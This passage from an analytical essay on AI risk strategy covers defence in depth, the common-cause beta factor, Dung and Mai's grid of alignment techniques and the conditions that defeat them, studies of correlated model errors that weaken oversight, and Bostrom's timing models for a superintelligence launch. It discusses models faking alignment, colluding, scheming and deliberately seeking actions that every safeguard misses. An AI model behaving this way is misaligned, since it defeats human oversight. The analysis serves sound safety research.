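The disagreement also affects which projects to fund. Suppose a funder gives equal weight to two views, one putting humanity's chance of survival at 2 percent and the other at 50. They can fund a project that adds 0.5 to the log-odds if the pessimistic view is right, or one that adds 0.1 if the optimistic view is right. The first project is five times as good measured in log-odds, but it raises the chance of survival only from 2 percent to 3.3, while the second raises it from 50 percent to 52.5, a gain twice as large. Judged by probability, even a convinced pessimist has a reason to favour work that helps if the pessimism is mistaken.

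Yudkowsky distrusts that sort of reasoning. He thinks people who plan around one comfortable but unlikely assumption usually add more, and soon they are planning for a very improbable case. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each with a 30 percent chance of being true, is planning for a case with a probability of 0.24 percent. This is a fair warning about people who forget the odds they started with, but it isn't an objection to a calculation that keeps track of them.

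Defenders of log-odds compare humanity to a gambler who expects to make many more bets. The gambler does well to stake a fraction of their money each time, because gains multiply. Improvements in the odds of survival also multiply, so ten doublings raise a 0.1 percent chance to about 51 percent. The first doubling adds a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds about 17 points, but the last gain depends on the nine doublings before it. On this view, people should maximise the probability of survival in the long run and use log-odds as a short-run guide when starting from a bad position.

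The reader who raised the objection replied that anyone who expected ten more doublings ought to think survival likely already. That seems right, and it limits the defence. Using log-odds is a fair way to credit early work whose payoff depends on later work, but it is a poor way to choose between risky plans, and it doesn't make a small gain in the chance of survival any larger.

### When several things must all go right

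In a simple model of the weakest-link argument, safety requires five things: a sound training method, tests that catch deception, security against theft, a developer willing to stop, and rivals who don't race ahead. If each has a 50 percent chance and they are independent, the chance of getting all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3.1 percent.

If safety needs five independent things to go right, and each has a 50 percent chance, the chance that all five go right is about 3.1 percent. Improving one of them from 50 to 75 percent raises the total to 4.7 percent, a gain of 1.6 points. If the other four each had a 90 percent chance, the same improvement would raise the total from 33 to 49 percent. In general, the gain equals the improvement in one part multiplied by the chance that all the others go right, so it is zero only if another part is certain to fail.

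In either case the improvement multiplies the total by one and a half. Improving all five parts from 50 to 75 percent, one after another, raises the total to 24 percent. The first improvement adds 1.6 points and the fifth adds 7.9, although the work is the same and the order could have been different. It would therefore be a mistake to abandon the first improvement because it added so little.

Improving one part adds exactly nothing only if another part has no chance of going right, but the gain can be close to zero. If one of five parts has a 1 percent chance and the other four have 50 percent each, raising one of those four to 75 percent adds only 0.03 percentage points to the chance that all five go right. Raising the worst part from 1 percent to 2 would double the total, as much as making one of the others certain. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar point about research questions: one sub-question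 may hold almost all of the difficulty, so answering the others helps very little. This is the reasonable core of Soares's complaint about work that misses the hard parts of alignment. It supports choosing carefully which part to improve much more than it supports improving nothing.

Assuming that the parts are independent makes the model's estimate too low. Whether alignment turns out to be easy or hard probably affects several parts at once. Suppose there is an even chance of an easy world, where each part has a 90 percent chance of going right, and a hard world, where each has a 10 percent chance. Each part still has a 50 percent chance overall, but the chance that all five go right rises from 3.1 percent to about 30 percent, nearly all of it from the easy world.

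### Safeguards in layers

Where several safeguards could each stop the same disaster, the disaster needs all of them to fail, and multiplying probabilities helps the defenders.

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), use this to analyse extinction risks in general. For any danger to kill everyone, three things must happen. People must fail to prevent a catastrophe, then fail to contain it before it becomes global, and then fail to survive and recover. The probability of extinction is the product of the three chances:

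p = c × g × e.

Halving any one of these chances halves p. So Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise comparing the chances by how many times the same money could halve each one, rather than by how many percentage points it could cut. A chance close to 100 percent is usually the hardest to halve. For instance, people couldn't do much to keep the damage from a large asteroid impact local, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on deflecting asteroids and storing food. They recommend funding all three layers when the budget is large and each layer has a decent chance of working, because the cheap improvements in any one layer run out.

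One of the paper's examples is an AI that unexpectedly learns to improve itself quickly and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. The paper classes this as a threat that would deliberately pursue survivors. If so, the last layer may be nearly useless against it, because hiding from a capable pursuer is much harder than waiting out a famine. Survival would then depend mostly on prevention and response.

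The value of halving a risk depends on how large the risk is and whether it recurs. Howes observes that halving a one-off risk from 50 percent to 25 saves far more than halving it from 1 percent to 0.5. If these are yearly risks and the halving is permanent, halving the smaller risk is worth more, because it adds 100 years to humanity's expected survival, while halving the larger one adds 2. He also points out that people face several dangers, each with its own layers, and must escape them all, so a safeguard against one does not protect them from the rest.

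The calculations so far leave out links between the layers, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge. Those links can matter more than the quality of any single safeguard. If three safeguards around an AI system each miss 10 percent of dangerous actions and fail independently, all three miss the same action 0.1 percent of the time. But if a fifth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all three together, that cause alone lets through 2 percent of dangerous actions, which makes the combined failure rate about twenty times as high.

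Safety engineers call that fifth the beta factor. If q is the failure rate of each safeguard, n the number of safeguards and β the shared fraction, the combined failure rate is roughly

βq + ((1 − β)q)^n.

Adding safeguards shrinks only the second term. In the example, adding more safeguards leaves the rate at about 2 percent, while halving the shared fraction lowers it to about 1.1 percent. Even with the common cause, three safeguards fail together only a fifth as often as one safeguard fails alone, so this partial protection is well worth having. But someone who assumes the safeguards fail independently will think the protection is twenty times better than it is.

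Engineers have to estimate β from the design of the system. *Common-Cause Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, estimates it from public information for roughly 30 systems that control physical machines. For most of those advertised as redundant, the estimate is above 5 percent. The preprint argues that a claim of redundancy means little if the maker doesn't disclose β.

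### Do alignment techniques share their weaknesses?

The philosopher Leonard Dung and the machine learning researcher Florian Mai applied this reasoning to alignment. The science journalism project Foom reports that Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published plans that appeal to defence in depth, meaning several redundant protections against the same failure. Dung told Foom that there had been little systematic thinking about what defence in depth requires.

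Dung and Mai (2025) start from two extreme cases in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten techniques each fail 10 percent of the time, independently of one another, they all fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten are no better than one. To find out where alignment stands between these extremes, Dung and Mai considered every pairing of seven techniques with seven conditions that might make a technique fail.

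The conditions are:

- developers can't or won't pay the technique's cost in money or performance
- AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps
- models learn early in training to fake good behaviour
- AI systems collude with one another
- training on something narrow, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment
- judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it
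- good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations

This is how their grid comes out:

| Technique | How it works | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback (RLHF) | People rate a model's answers, and training rewards the ones they prefer | Capability jumps, early faking, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad carry-over |
| AI feedback (RLAIF) | An AI does the rating, guided by written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
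| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six as AI feedback |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Capability jumps, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard judging, bad carry-over; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Early faking, bad carry-over |
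| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | Cost; capability jumps and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | Cost, bad carry-over |

The three cheapest techniques, at the top, have almost the same weaknesses. According to Dung and Mai, this is because all three adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities and rely on someone being able to judge its work. Combining them therefore gives much less protection than combining three techniques with different weaknesses would. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have different weaknesses but cost so much that companies in a race may never use them, though Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might.

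The most useful pair in the grid is debate and representation engineering. Debate could expose a model that fakes good behaviour, which representation engineering might miss, while representation engineering still works under most of the conditions that make debate fail. Bad carry-over is the only weakness they share in the grid. Nobody knows yet whether debate works in practice, or whether developers can combine it with current training methods.

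The grid also shows why researchers might prefer a less reliable safeguard if its failures overlap less with those of the safeguard they already have. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10 percent of the time. If a second one also fails 10 percent of the time, but four-fifths of its failures coincide with those of the first, both fail together 8 percent of the time. If the second instead fails 30 percent of the time, but independently of the first, both fail together only 3 percent of the time.

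Dung and Mai reached these results by reasoning rather than experiment, and they call them exploratory. A cross in the grid means that a condition might defeat a technique, not how likely that is. They also chose conditions general enough to affect many techniques, which makes overlap easier to find. They left out monitoring, safety testing and other measures that limit the harm from a badly aligned model, and those may fail for different reasons. Their text and grid also disagree in places. For example, the text lists faking and collusion as dangers for iterated amplification, but the grid has no cross for either. The broad contrast between the techniques that take few extra resources and the rest still holds, but the grid isn't a sound basis for calculating risk.

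### Measured failures

It is hard to measure how often alignment techniques fail together, because the failures that matter most haven't happened yet. Researchers have instead measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, which is directly relevant to safety plans in which one model checks another.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. They do so more often if they come from the same developer, and also if both are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), using a different measure that also corrects for accuracy, likewise finds that models' mistakes become more similar as capability rises. So as models improve, a second model may become less likely to catch what the first one missed, just as people come to rely on AI to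 find errors they can't see themselves.

Buying the second model from another company doesn't guarantee that it will fail independently of the first. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that models can differ in maker, size and architecture and still behave alike. It uses 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts to estimate how differently they produce text, and finds that these estimates help predict which pairs will fail together on other tasks. A test like this could help a developer choose a reviewer that is less likely to miss the first model's mistakes.

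The most detailed measurement repeats a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program without communicating. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to AI coding agents built on 23 models. They accepted 48 of the programs and ran each on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Most of the shared errors came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

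Ron and colleagues then combined the programs in every possible group of three and let the majority decide. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, a useful reduction of about two-thirds. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million inputs.

The average also combines very different results. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 had no failures. The totals imply that the others averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than a typical program working alone. In those groups, at least two members usually shared a fault, and voting gave no benefit on average. Someone choosing a group would want to know which kind it was, but a short test might not show this, because all 48 programs had already passed a screening of 200 cases.

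A safety process that uses one model in every role runs the same risk. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that AI writes, reviews and attacks in testing. If one model does all three jobs, it may introduce a flaw when writing the code, miss it in review and fail to attack it in testing.

All these measurements concern unintentional mistakes. A misaligned model trying to get past its safeguards would deliberately look for an action that all of them miss, so even a small shared weakness could matter much more than its share of ordinary failures suggests.

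Evidence about safety can also have a common cause of failure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses how developers might combine many pieces of AI-produced research into one judgement about whether a system is safe. Several studies might each find that a model is unlikely to be scheming, meaning secretly working towards its own goals. If they all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, and that theory is wrong, the true chance of scheming is much higher than the studies together suggest, even if each is sound on its own terms. The paper recommends relying on fewer pieces of evidence where possible, and using methods from safety engineering to map which findings share assumptions.

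## When is buying time worth what it costs?

According to the postponement argument, a delay that ends before anyone has solved alignment changes only the date of the catastrophe. Delay also does harm, because people go on dying of illness and old age while the world stays exposed to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that a safe superintelligence might reduce. A short calculation that weighs this harm against the gain in safety can still favour delay, even if nobody ever finds a decisive solution.

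### The timing rule

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) describes a minimal model that Binder published in 2021. Humanity chooses when to launch a superintelligence. Until then it faces a background hazard of m a year, the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. The launch itself goes fatally wrong with probability p, which falls as safety work advances. In the simplest version, a successful launch also ends the background hazard. If humanity launches after t years, its chance of surviving both dangers is

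S = e^(−mt) × (1 − p).

The first factor is the chance of lasting until the launch, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Waiting lowers the first and raises the second. If p falls at a steady proportional rate r, then S changes at the rate

dS/dt = e^(−mt) × [rp − m(1 − p)].

Here rp is the launch risk that another year of work removes. The term m(1 − p) is the cost of that year, the chance that some other disaster strikes first and prevents a launch that would have gone well. Waiting pays as long as rp is the larger of the two, which is until p has fallen to

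p* = m / (m + r).

Starting from a risk of p₀, that takes ln(p₀/p*)/r years.

Suppose the launch risk is 20 percent today and falls at a rate of 10 percent a year. If the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, p*, the launch risk at which further waiting stops improving the chance of survival, is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. Humanity should then wait about 30 years, which raises its chance of surviving both dangers from 80 percent to 96 percent. If the background hazard is 0.75 percent a year, p* is about 7 percent, humanity should wait about 10 years, and its chance of survival rises only to 86 percent.

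Much shorter delays also help. With the lower background hazard, a one-year delay raises the chance of survival from 80 to 81.8 percent. A two-month delay, roughly what the AI Futures Project expected from a 60-to-90-day waiting period, adds about 0.3 percentage points. In a world of 8 billion people, that saves about 25 million lives in expectation.

Under this rule, delay can be worthwhile without a finished solution, as long as the risk is falling. If the launch risk p is 20 percent and the yearly chance m of a background disaster is 0.1 percent, another year is worth waiting if it removes more than 0.4 percent of the launch risk, which would lower it from 20 percent to 19.92 percent. Someone who puts the launch risk at 95 percent needs even less progress, about 0.005 percent of the risk a year, because a background disaster would rarely prevent a launch that was going to succeed. So a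 pessimist who rejects delay must think that safety work is achieving almost nothing.

Some pessimists think that delay will not reduce the risk from AI, at least in the near future. If alignment has a threshold, the risk might stay at 98 percent for twenty years and then drop to 10 percent when researchers cross it. A rule that weighs only the next year's reduction in risk against the background hazard would then recommend launching at once. That is terrible advice, because waiting the full twenty years, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year, raises the chance of survival from 2 percent to 88 percent. A five-year delay that ended in a launch would not improve long-run survival unless the threshold was closer than expected.

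The rule also shows why different parties might choose different launch dates. A government that thought it had a 1 percent chance of being overthrown each year might count that as part of its own background hazard. With the same rate of safety progress, it would launch once the risk fell to about 9 percent, while humanity as a whole should wait until it reached 1 percent. Safety research that lowered the risk from 12 percent to 8 percent could then lead the government to launch far too early for everyone else.

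### Bostrom's sums for people now alive

Bostrom finds much shorter waits by counting only the interests of people now alive. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, because medicine would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching now gives people a longer expected life than never launching whenever

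(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below about 97 percent. The cut-off depends heavily on how much superintelligence would extend life. If it added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would be 33 percent.

The choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting, so Bostrom then lets the risk fall over time. His death rates are m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

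p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

This is nearly the same as the timing rule. The small correction is there because people also value the years they live before the launch and remain mortal after it. These are the waits his formula gives for a range of starting risks and rates of safety progress:

| Risk at the start | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 25% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
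| 5% | none | none | none | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 6.5 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 8.1 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 8.8 years | 4.9 years | 2.0 years |

In the row for a 20 percent risk, the wait is shorter when progress is very slow or very fast. When the risk falls by 1 percent a year, the gain in safety is too small to justify the deaths during the delay. When it falls by 90 percent a year, the launch is soon safe enough that waiting longer would add little safety. The waits are longest when the starting risk is very high and progress is slow.

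Bostrom tests how much these results depend on people's preferences. If people care less about distant years, discounting them by 3 percent annually, the best wait grows from 8 months to 2.6 years for a risk that starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. If life after the launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best wait drops to zero. But even if life afterwards would be infinitely good, it would still be better to wait when the risk is above 34 percent, given the same discount rate and rate of progress, because only the chance of reaching that life would matter.

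Bostrom also accounts for people's reluctance to gamble with their remaining years. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled those years or killed them immediately. Accounting for this reluctance lengthens the waits somewhat, but he still finds that most are modest.

### Whose lives count

These results depend heavily on counting only people now alive. Bostrom acknowledges this and leaves the interests of future generations for later research. He also notes that his 2003 paper on the subject found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk and future people counted. Carlsmith calls ignoring future people in this context a glaring moral omission.

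The restriction to people now alive matters even to someone who gives future people only a little weight. In Bostrom's model, if the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the recommended wait is eight months. If humanity waited ten years instead, people now alive would lose about 9 percent of their expected remaining lifespan, but the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19 percent to 7 percent. Anyone who thinks the existence of all later generations is worth that loss should prefer the longer wait.

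In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom also leaves out most of what living people want. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for their children and parents, but thinks the two roughly cancel out, since the young would usually gain from waiting and the old from hurrying. But many people also care about humanity's future beyond anyone they will meet. Haggstrom doubts that the average person would accept a 20 percent, or even a 1 percent, chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to a thousand.

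Haggstrom also thinks nobody should take such a gamble for everyone without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A calculation of average lifespans can't settle who has the right to decide. Bostrom says that his models don't by themselves support any policy, and he acknowledges that people's interests conflict. Old, sick and poor people have less to lose from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would make the best launch date earlier.

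Bostrom's death rate also conflicts with his own count of deaths. He sets the rate at 2.5 percent a year because people have about 40 years left on average, which would mean 200 million deaths a year in a world of 8 billion. But he also writes that 170,000 people die every day, which is about 62 million a year, or less than 0.8 percent. Carlsmith uses 0.75 percent and thinks Bostrom's figure is considerably too high.

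Carlsmith's figure of 0.75 percent is better for a short delay. Most deaths come late in life, so far fewer people would die during a few years of waiting than a constant rate of 2.5 percent implies. Using 0.75 percent in Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait in the example from 8 months to about 11 years. Eight months is too short, but 11 years is probably too long, because the death rate among people now alive would rise as they aged.

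In a simpler calculation of his own, Carlsmith assumes that each year of delay carries a 0.75 percent risk of death for each person now alive, or a 0.1 percent risk of existential catastrophe for civilization. He argues that even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers completely, delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be quite easy for at least a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

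A 20 percent risk that falls by a tenth each year drops by about 2 points in the first year, so at first it easily clears that bar. A 2 percent risk falling at the same rate would drop by about 0.2 points, which clears only the lower end. Carlsmith therefore criticizes advocates who would pause AI for a 1 percent risk without asking how quickly the risk is falling, or who would allow development to resume only after something like a formal proof of safety. He adds that the background hazard may rise during a delay, for example if weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons.

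These are judgements about r, the rate at which risk falls. Gan has modelled what a planner should do when the productivity of safety research is unknown.

### When waiting teaches nobody anything

The postponement argument is strongest when r is zero, because the risk at launch is then the same however long people wait, and each year of waiting adds only the background hazard. Someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival should launch at once unless the launch is certain to fail. The alternative is never to launch and to accept that some other disaster will eventually come.

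Even if the launch were certain to kill everyone, postponing it by a year would give 8 billion people another year of life each. That is as many years as 200 million people would live if each had 40 years left. So the delay would still matter to the people who would die, for the same reason that a patient with an incurable disease might want another year.

Delaying a launch that might succeed gives people an extra year but reduces their chance of a much longer life. In Bostrom's model, if nothing is learned during the delay, waiting is better only when the risk is above 97 percent, the same threshold as for never launching rather than launching now. At a 50 percent risk, a year's delay lowers each person's life expectancy by about sixteen years, because some people would die before a launch that might have given them 1,400 more.

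That cut-off depends on how people value distant years. A discount rate of 3 percent a year lowers it from 97 percent to 44 percent, and a rate of 5 percent lowers it to 32 percent. People who care mostly about the next few decades would therefore have good reason to postpone a launch with a 50 percent risk, even if nobody learned anything in the meantime.

A year with no progress of any kind is also hard to imagine. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that a year for the whole world is eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that needs to go to something useful. Relations between countries change, and public opinion can move quickly, as it did in February 2020 at the start of the Covid pandemic. A year's delay might also lead people to agree to another. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI often treat any finite obstacle, such as a temporary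 delay, as if it were no obstacle.

### How a pause wears out

The timing rule assumes humanity can choose the launch date. In practice, a delay lasts only as long as every developer able to build the dangerous system observes it.

The easiest delay to arrange is for a leading developer to pause until a competitor catches up. This needs no treaty or new regulator, but the pause can last only as long as the developer's lead. In 2022, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez guessed that the most safety-conscious companies were more than six months ahead of less cautious rivals. Bostrom wrote in 2026 that it was unclear who was ahead, and that any lead was only a few months. He thinks the competitor might also agree to stop if the evidence of danger were strong, which would extend the pause until the next one caught up.

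Governments can slow a technology for much longer. Grace's examples include human cloning, nuclear power and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s. The ban shows that restraint can last for decades even when the technology is valuable, and that many people can die as a result.

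AI may be harder to hold back than vaccines, because better algorithms would eventually let a rival with far fewer chips catch up with developers who had paused. Governments can monitor large data centres and the supply of advanced chips, but they can't easily check whether a foreign team is working on better algorithms.

Carlsmith calculated how fast this might happen from a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) collects newer estimates. One is for the price of running openly available models at a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. After allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut that price by a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. For training, the paper cites a halving time of 8.4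 months for compute requirements, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. This is close to the rate for running models, at a factor of about 2.7 a year.

Other researchers have reached similar figures. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimated halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months.

A rival trying to match a paused leader might move much faster than that. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing level of capability falls by a factor of about 60 a year when averaged across capability levels with subjective weights, or about 16 when taking the median. In replies to readers, the author preferred the median because a few unusual models affect it less.

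At these rates, a rival that starts with a tenth or a hundredth of a paused leader's compute would draw level after the following times:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Rival with 10% of the compute | Rival with 1% of the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.54× (low end of the October 2026 range) | 5.3 years | 10.7 years |
| 3.22× (October 2026 central estimate) | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |
| 6.75× (high end of that range) | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
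| 16× (MIRI's median) | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| 60× (MIRI's weighted average) | 7 months | 1.1 years |

The first three rows are rough because they use a rate for running models in place of a rate for training them. The catch-up rates are more directly relevant, since the rival only needs to reach a level that someone else has already reached. But some of that speed probably comes from copying stronger models, which wouldn't help a rival go further once it had caught up.

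Algorithmic progress might also slow during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency comes from growing compute, not from the passage of time. The compute used for notable models grew about fourfold a year, and some innovations help mainly at large scale. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two of these: the switch to the transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, a pause that froze compute would also slow algorithmic progress, and a small secret project would gain less from the new ideas than a large company would. But AI systems that do AI research could speed progress up, as Carlsmith notes.

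Yearly gains in AI capability at a fixed training budget are very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many AI tests on a common scale, finds a range of 0.1 to 1.6 capability units.

A government could lower the limit on compute as algorithms improve. At the central rate, the limit would have to fall by a factor of about 33 over three years to keep capabilities where they were. At MIRI's median rate, it would have to fall by a factor of about 4,000, and the rules would soon cover computers that are much more ordinary. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could still be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years. He is much less hopeful about pauses lasting decades.

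This kind of erosion adds to m in the timing rule. If each year of delay carries a 1 percent chance that a reckless rival launches a fatal system first, the best wait drops from 30 years to 7, given a launch risk of 20 percent that falls at 10 percent a year. Once the total hazard of waiting reaches 2.5 percent a year, the careful developer gains nothing by waiting. A planner therefore needs to know how fast rivals are catching up as well as how fast safety is improving, and both rates may change during the pause.

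### Should researchers buy time or do the research?

Before governments and company leaders took much interest in delay, people worried about AI had to decide how to divide their own efforts. Larsen and his co-authors argued in 2022 that about half of alignment researchers should work on buying time and half directly on alignment. They estimated that about 80 percent were then working directly on alignment.

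Their examples of buying time included developing tests that reveal dangerous behaviour in AI models, writing papers that demonstrate alignment problems in real systems, and holding meetings where staff from rival companies could come to trust one another. Campaigning was not their main focus. They hoped companies would slow down if their leaders understood the danger and had concrete precautions to take.

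Larsen and colleagues argued mainly that delaying dangerous AI gives every other researcher more time to work. If 300 people are doing alignment research, someone who joins them for a year adds one researcher-year. Someone who spends that year delaying dangerous AI by slightly more than a day adds just as much, because all 300 get the extra time. They roughly estimated that an hour spent buying time would produce between 1.5 and 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality.

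Buying time looks less favourable when many people switch to it than when one person does. If the share of researchers doing research fell from 80 percent to 50, research would fall by more than a third, assuming all of them were equally productive. With five years left, the people who switched would need to gain three extra years to make up the loss. Larsen and colleagues anticipated this objection and argued that researchers are very unequal. They thought the best might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the typical one, and that a typical researcher would therefore do more good by buying time for the best than by continuing to research. They wanted people with promising ideas to keep doing research.

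Oliver Habryka, who commented on the post, thought the world would be a lot worse if more people followed this advice. He feared that a community built around persuasion would start to exaggerate and lose its ability to think clearly. He also thought that warning people about powerful AI often made them want to build it, and that some attempts to buy time had therefore shortened the time available. He said buying time was among the best candidates for his own work, but he worried about thousands of inexperienced people attempting it.

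This objection is serious because the multiplier applies to losses as well as gains. Someone who accidentally brings dangerous AI forward by a day takes that day from every alignment researcher. An effort that is equally likely to speed AI up or slow it down by the same amount has no expected benefit, however many researchers there are.

Other readers questioned the division. One pointed out that researchers may never reach a moment when the problem is solved, and that reliability may only increase gradually. The same reader added that getting companies to adopt existing safety methods is valuable whether or not it delays anything. Another observed that many safety researchers inside AI companies were already buying time by persuading their employers not to release unsafe systems.

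The choice between technical research and buying time is less stark than the argument made it seem. In the timing rule, a year's delay reduces risk by rp, and r depends on people doing technical work. If they all left to buy time, the delay would reduce risk very little. But a strong research programme with six months left may also achieve less than a weaker one with three years. By 2026, employees of the AI companies were also asking governments for ways to slow development, so buying time no longer depended mainly on alignment researchers giving up their research.

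### Early months and late months

Larsen and colleagues thought that time gained just before dangerous AI arrives would be the most valuable. By then there would be more alignment researchers, and they would know more about the systems they had to make safe. They could also use advanced AI assistants, which might make a year of research 5 to 10 times as productive. A general slowdown years earlier would give the growing field more time, but researchers would not yet have those assistants.

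Bostrom builds a similar idea into a more detailed model. Before AGI exists, safety work advances at a moderate pace. Once developers have a deployable AGI, they can study the real system, and safety progress is very fast for some weeks or months. It stays fast for about another year, then slows as researchers run out of easier problems. In most of his scenarios, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years once a deployable AGI exists. In some, it's also worth speeding up development beforehand to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner.

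Grace considered the same argument in 2022 and thought it could go either way. She thought that if people can slow AI only by a limited amount, it may be better to save the slowing for later, but she knew of no decisive analysis.

Pausing after an AGI is built but before it is deployed may be dangerous. The company still has to prevent the system from being stolen or escaping, and other developers may have systems nearly as capable. Bostrom finds that if the ordinary death rate doubled during the pause, the best pause would be only modestly shorter, but a larger hazard could change that result.

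Suppose again that the launch risk is 20 percent. An early year of research lowers that risk at a rate of 10 percent, with a background hazard of 0.1 percent, and raises the chance of survival from 80 percent to 81.8 percent. A late year lowers the risk five times as fast, but with a hazard of 2 percent, and raises the chance of survival to 86.1 percent. The late year remains better than the early one until the hazard of waiting reaches about 7 percent a year. If the hazard were 1 percent a month, the ceiling that the AI Futures Project suggested for a single company, the late year would lower the chance of survival to 78 percent, which is worse than launching at once.

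A late pause might also never happen. Someone who can have only one of the two years in this example should prefer the late one if it has at least a 30 percent chance of happening. Below that, the early year is better because its smaller gain is certain. Developers who hurry towards AGI in order to pause later are therefore betting that they will recognise the right moment, and that their rivals, investors and governments will let them stop.

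## Is a temporary cut in risk worth much if the danger returns?

A safeguard might get humanity through the arrival of superintelligence, but the next century could bring an equally great danger. If every century were that dangerous, surviving this one would gain little, because something else would soon end humanity anyway. This is the postponement argument applied to the very long run, and it seems to imply that only a solution that ends the danger for good would have great value.

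In *High risk, low reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad calculated the value of reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction, or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects). He was arguing against the claim that reducing it is astronomically valuable because so many people could live in the future. He calls the view that this risk is very high, say 20 percent this century, "existential risk pessimism". He found that pessimism often weakens the case for reducing the risk, although people usually suppose that it strengthens the case.

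### One century's worth

Thorstad starts from a model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v, and each carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

With a risk of 20 percent a century, the future is worth only 4v. With a risk of 0.1 percent, it is worth 999v.

Suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves every later risk alone. It raises the chance of surviving this century by fr. Survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for the later ones, which adds up to v/r. So the action adds

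fr × v/r = fv.

The risk r cancels out because, when r is high, a given fractional cut lowers the probability of catastrophe by more, but the future it protects has a lower expected value. Halving this century's risk adds half a century's value, whether the risk falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1. Removing all of this century's risk adds v, and removing all risk for the next five centuries adds 5v.

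Pessimism about the risk lowers the value of a cut more when people measure the cut in percentage points. A one-point cut is worth 0.5v when the risk is 2 percent, but only 0.05v when it is 20 percent.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one, because more people could be alive and living better. If a century's value grows with the square of the number of centuries elapsed, cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth is worth 4.5v instead of 0.1v. The same fractional cut is worth about 50,000v if the risk is 0.2 percent a century, so growth raises the value of the cut far more for people who think the risk is low than for those who think it is high.

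The economics paper *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that extinction risk makes even people who care about their descendants more impatient, so they have less incentive to invest in preventing extinction as the danger grows. It concludes that societies left to themselves will do too little, and argues for binding treaties and international coordination, including on AI safety.

### Complete or lasting?

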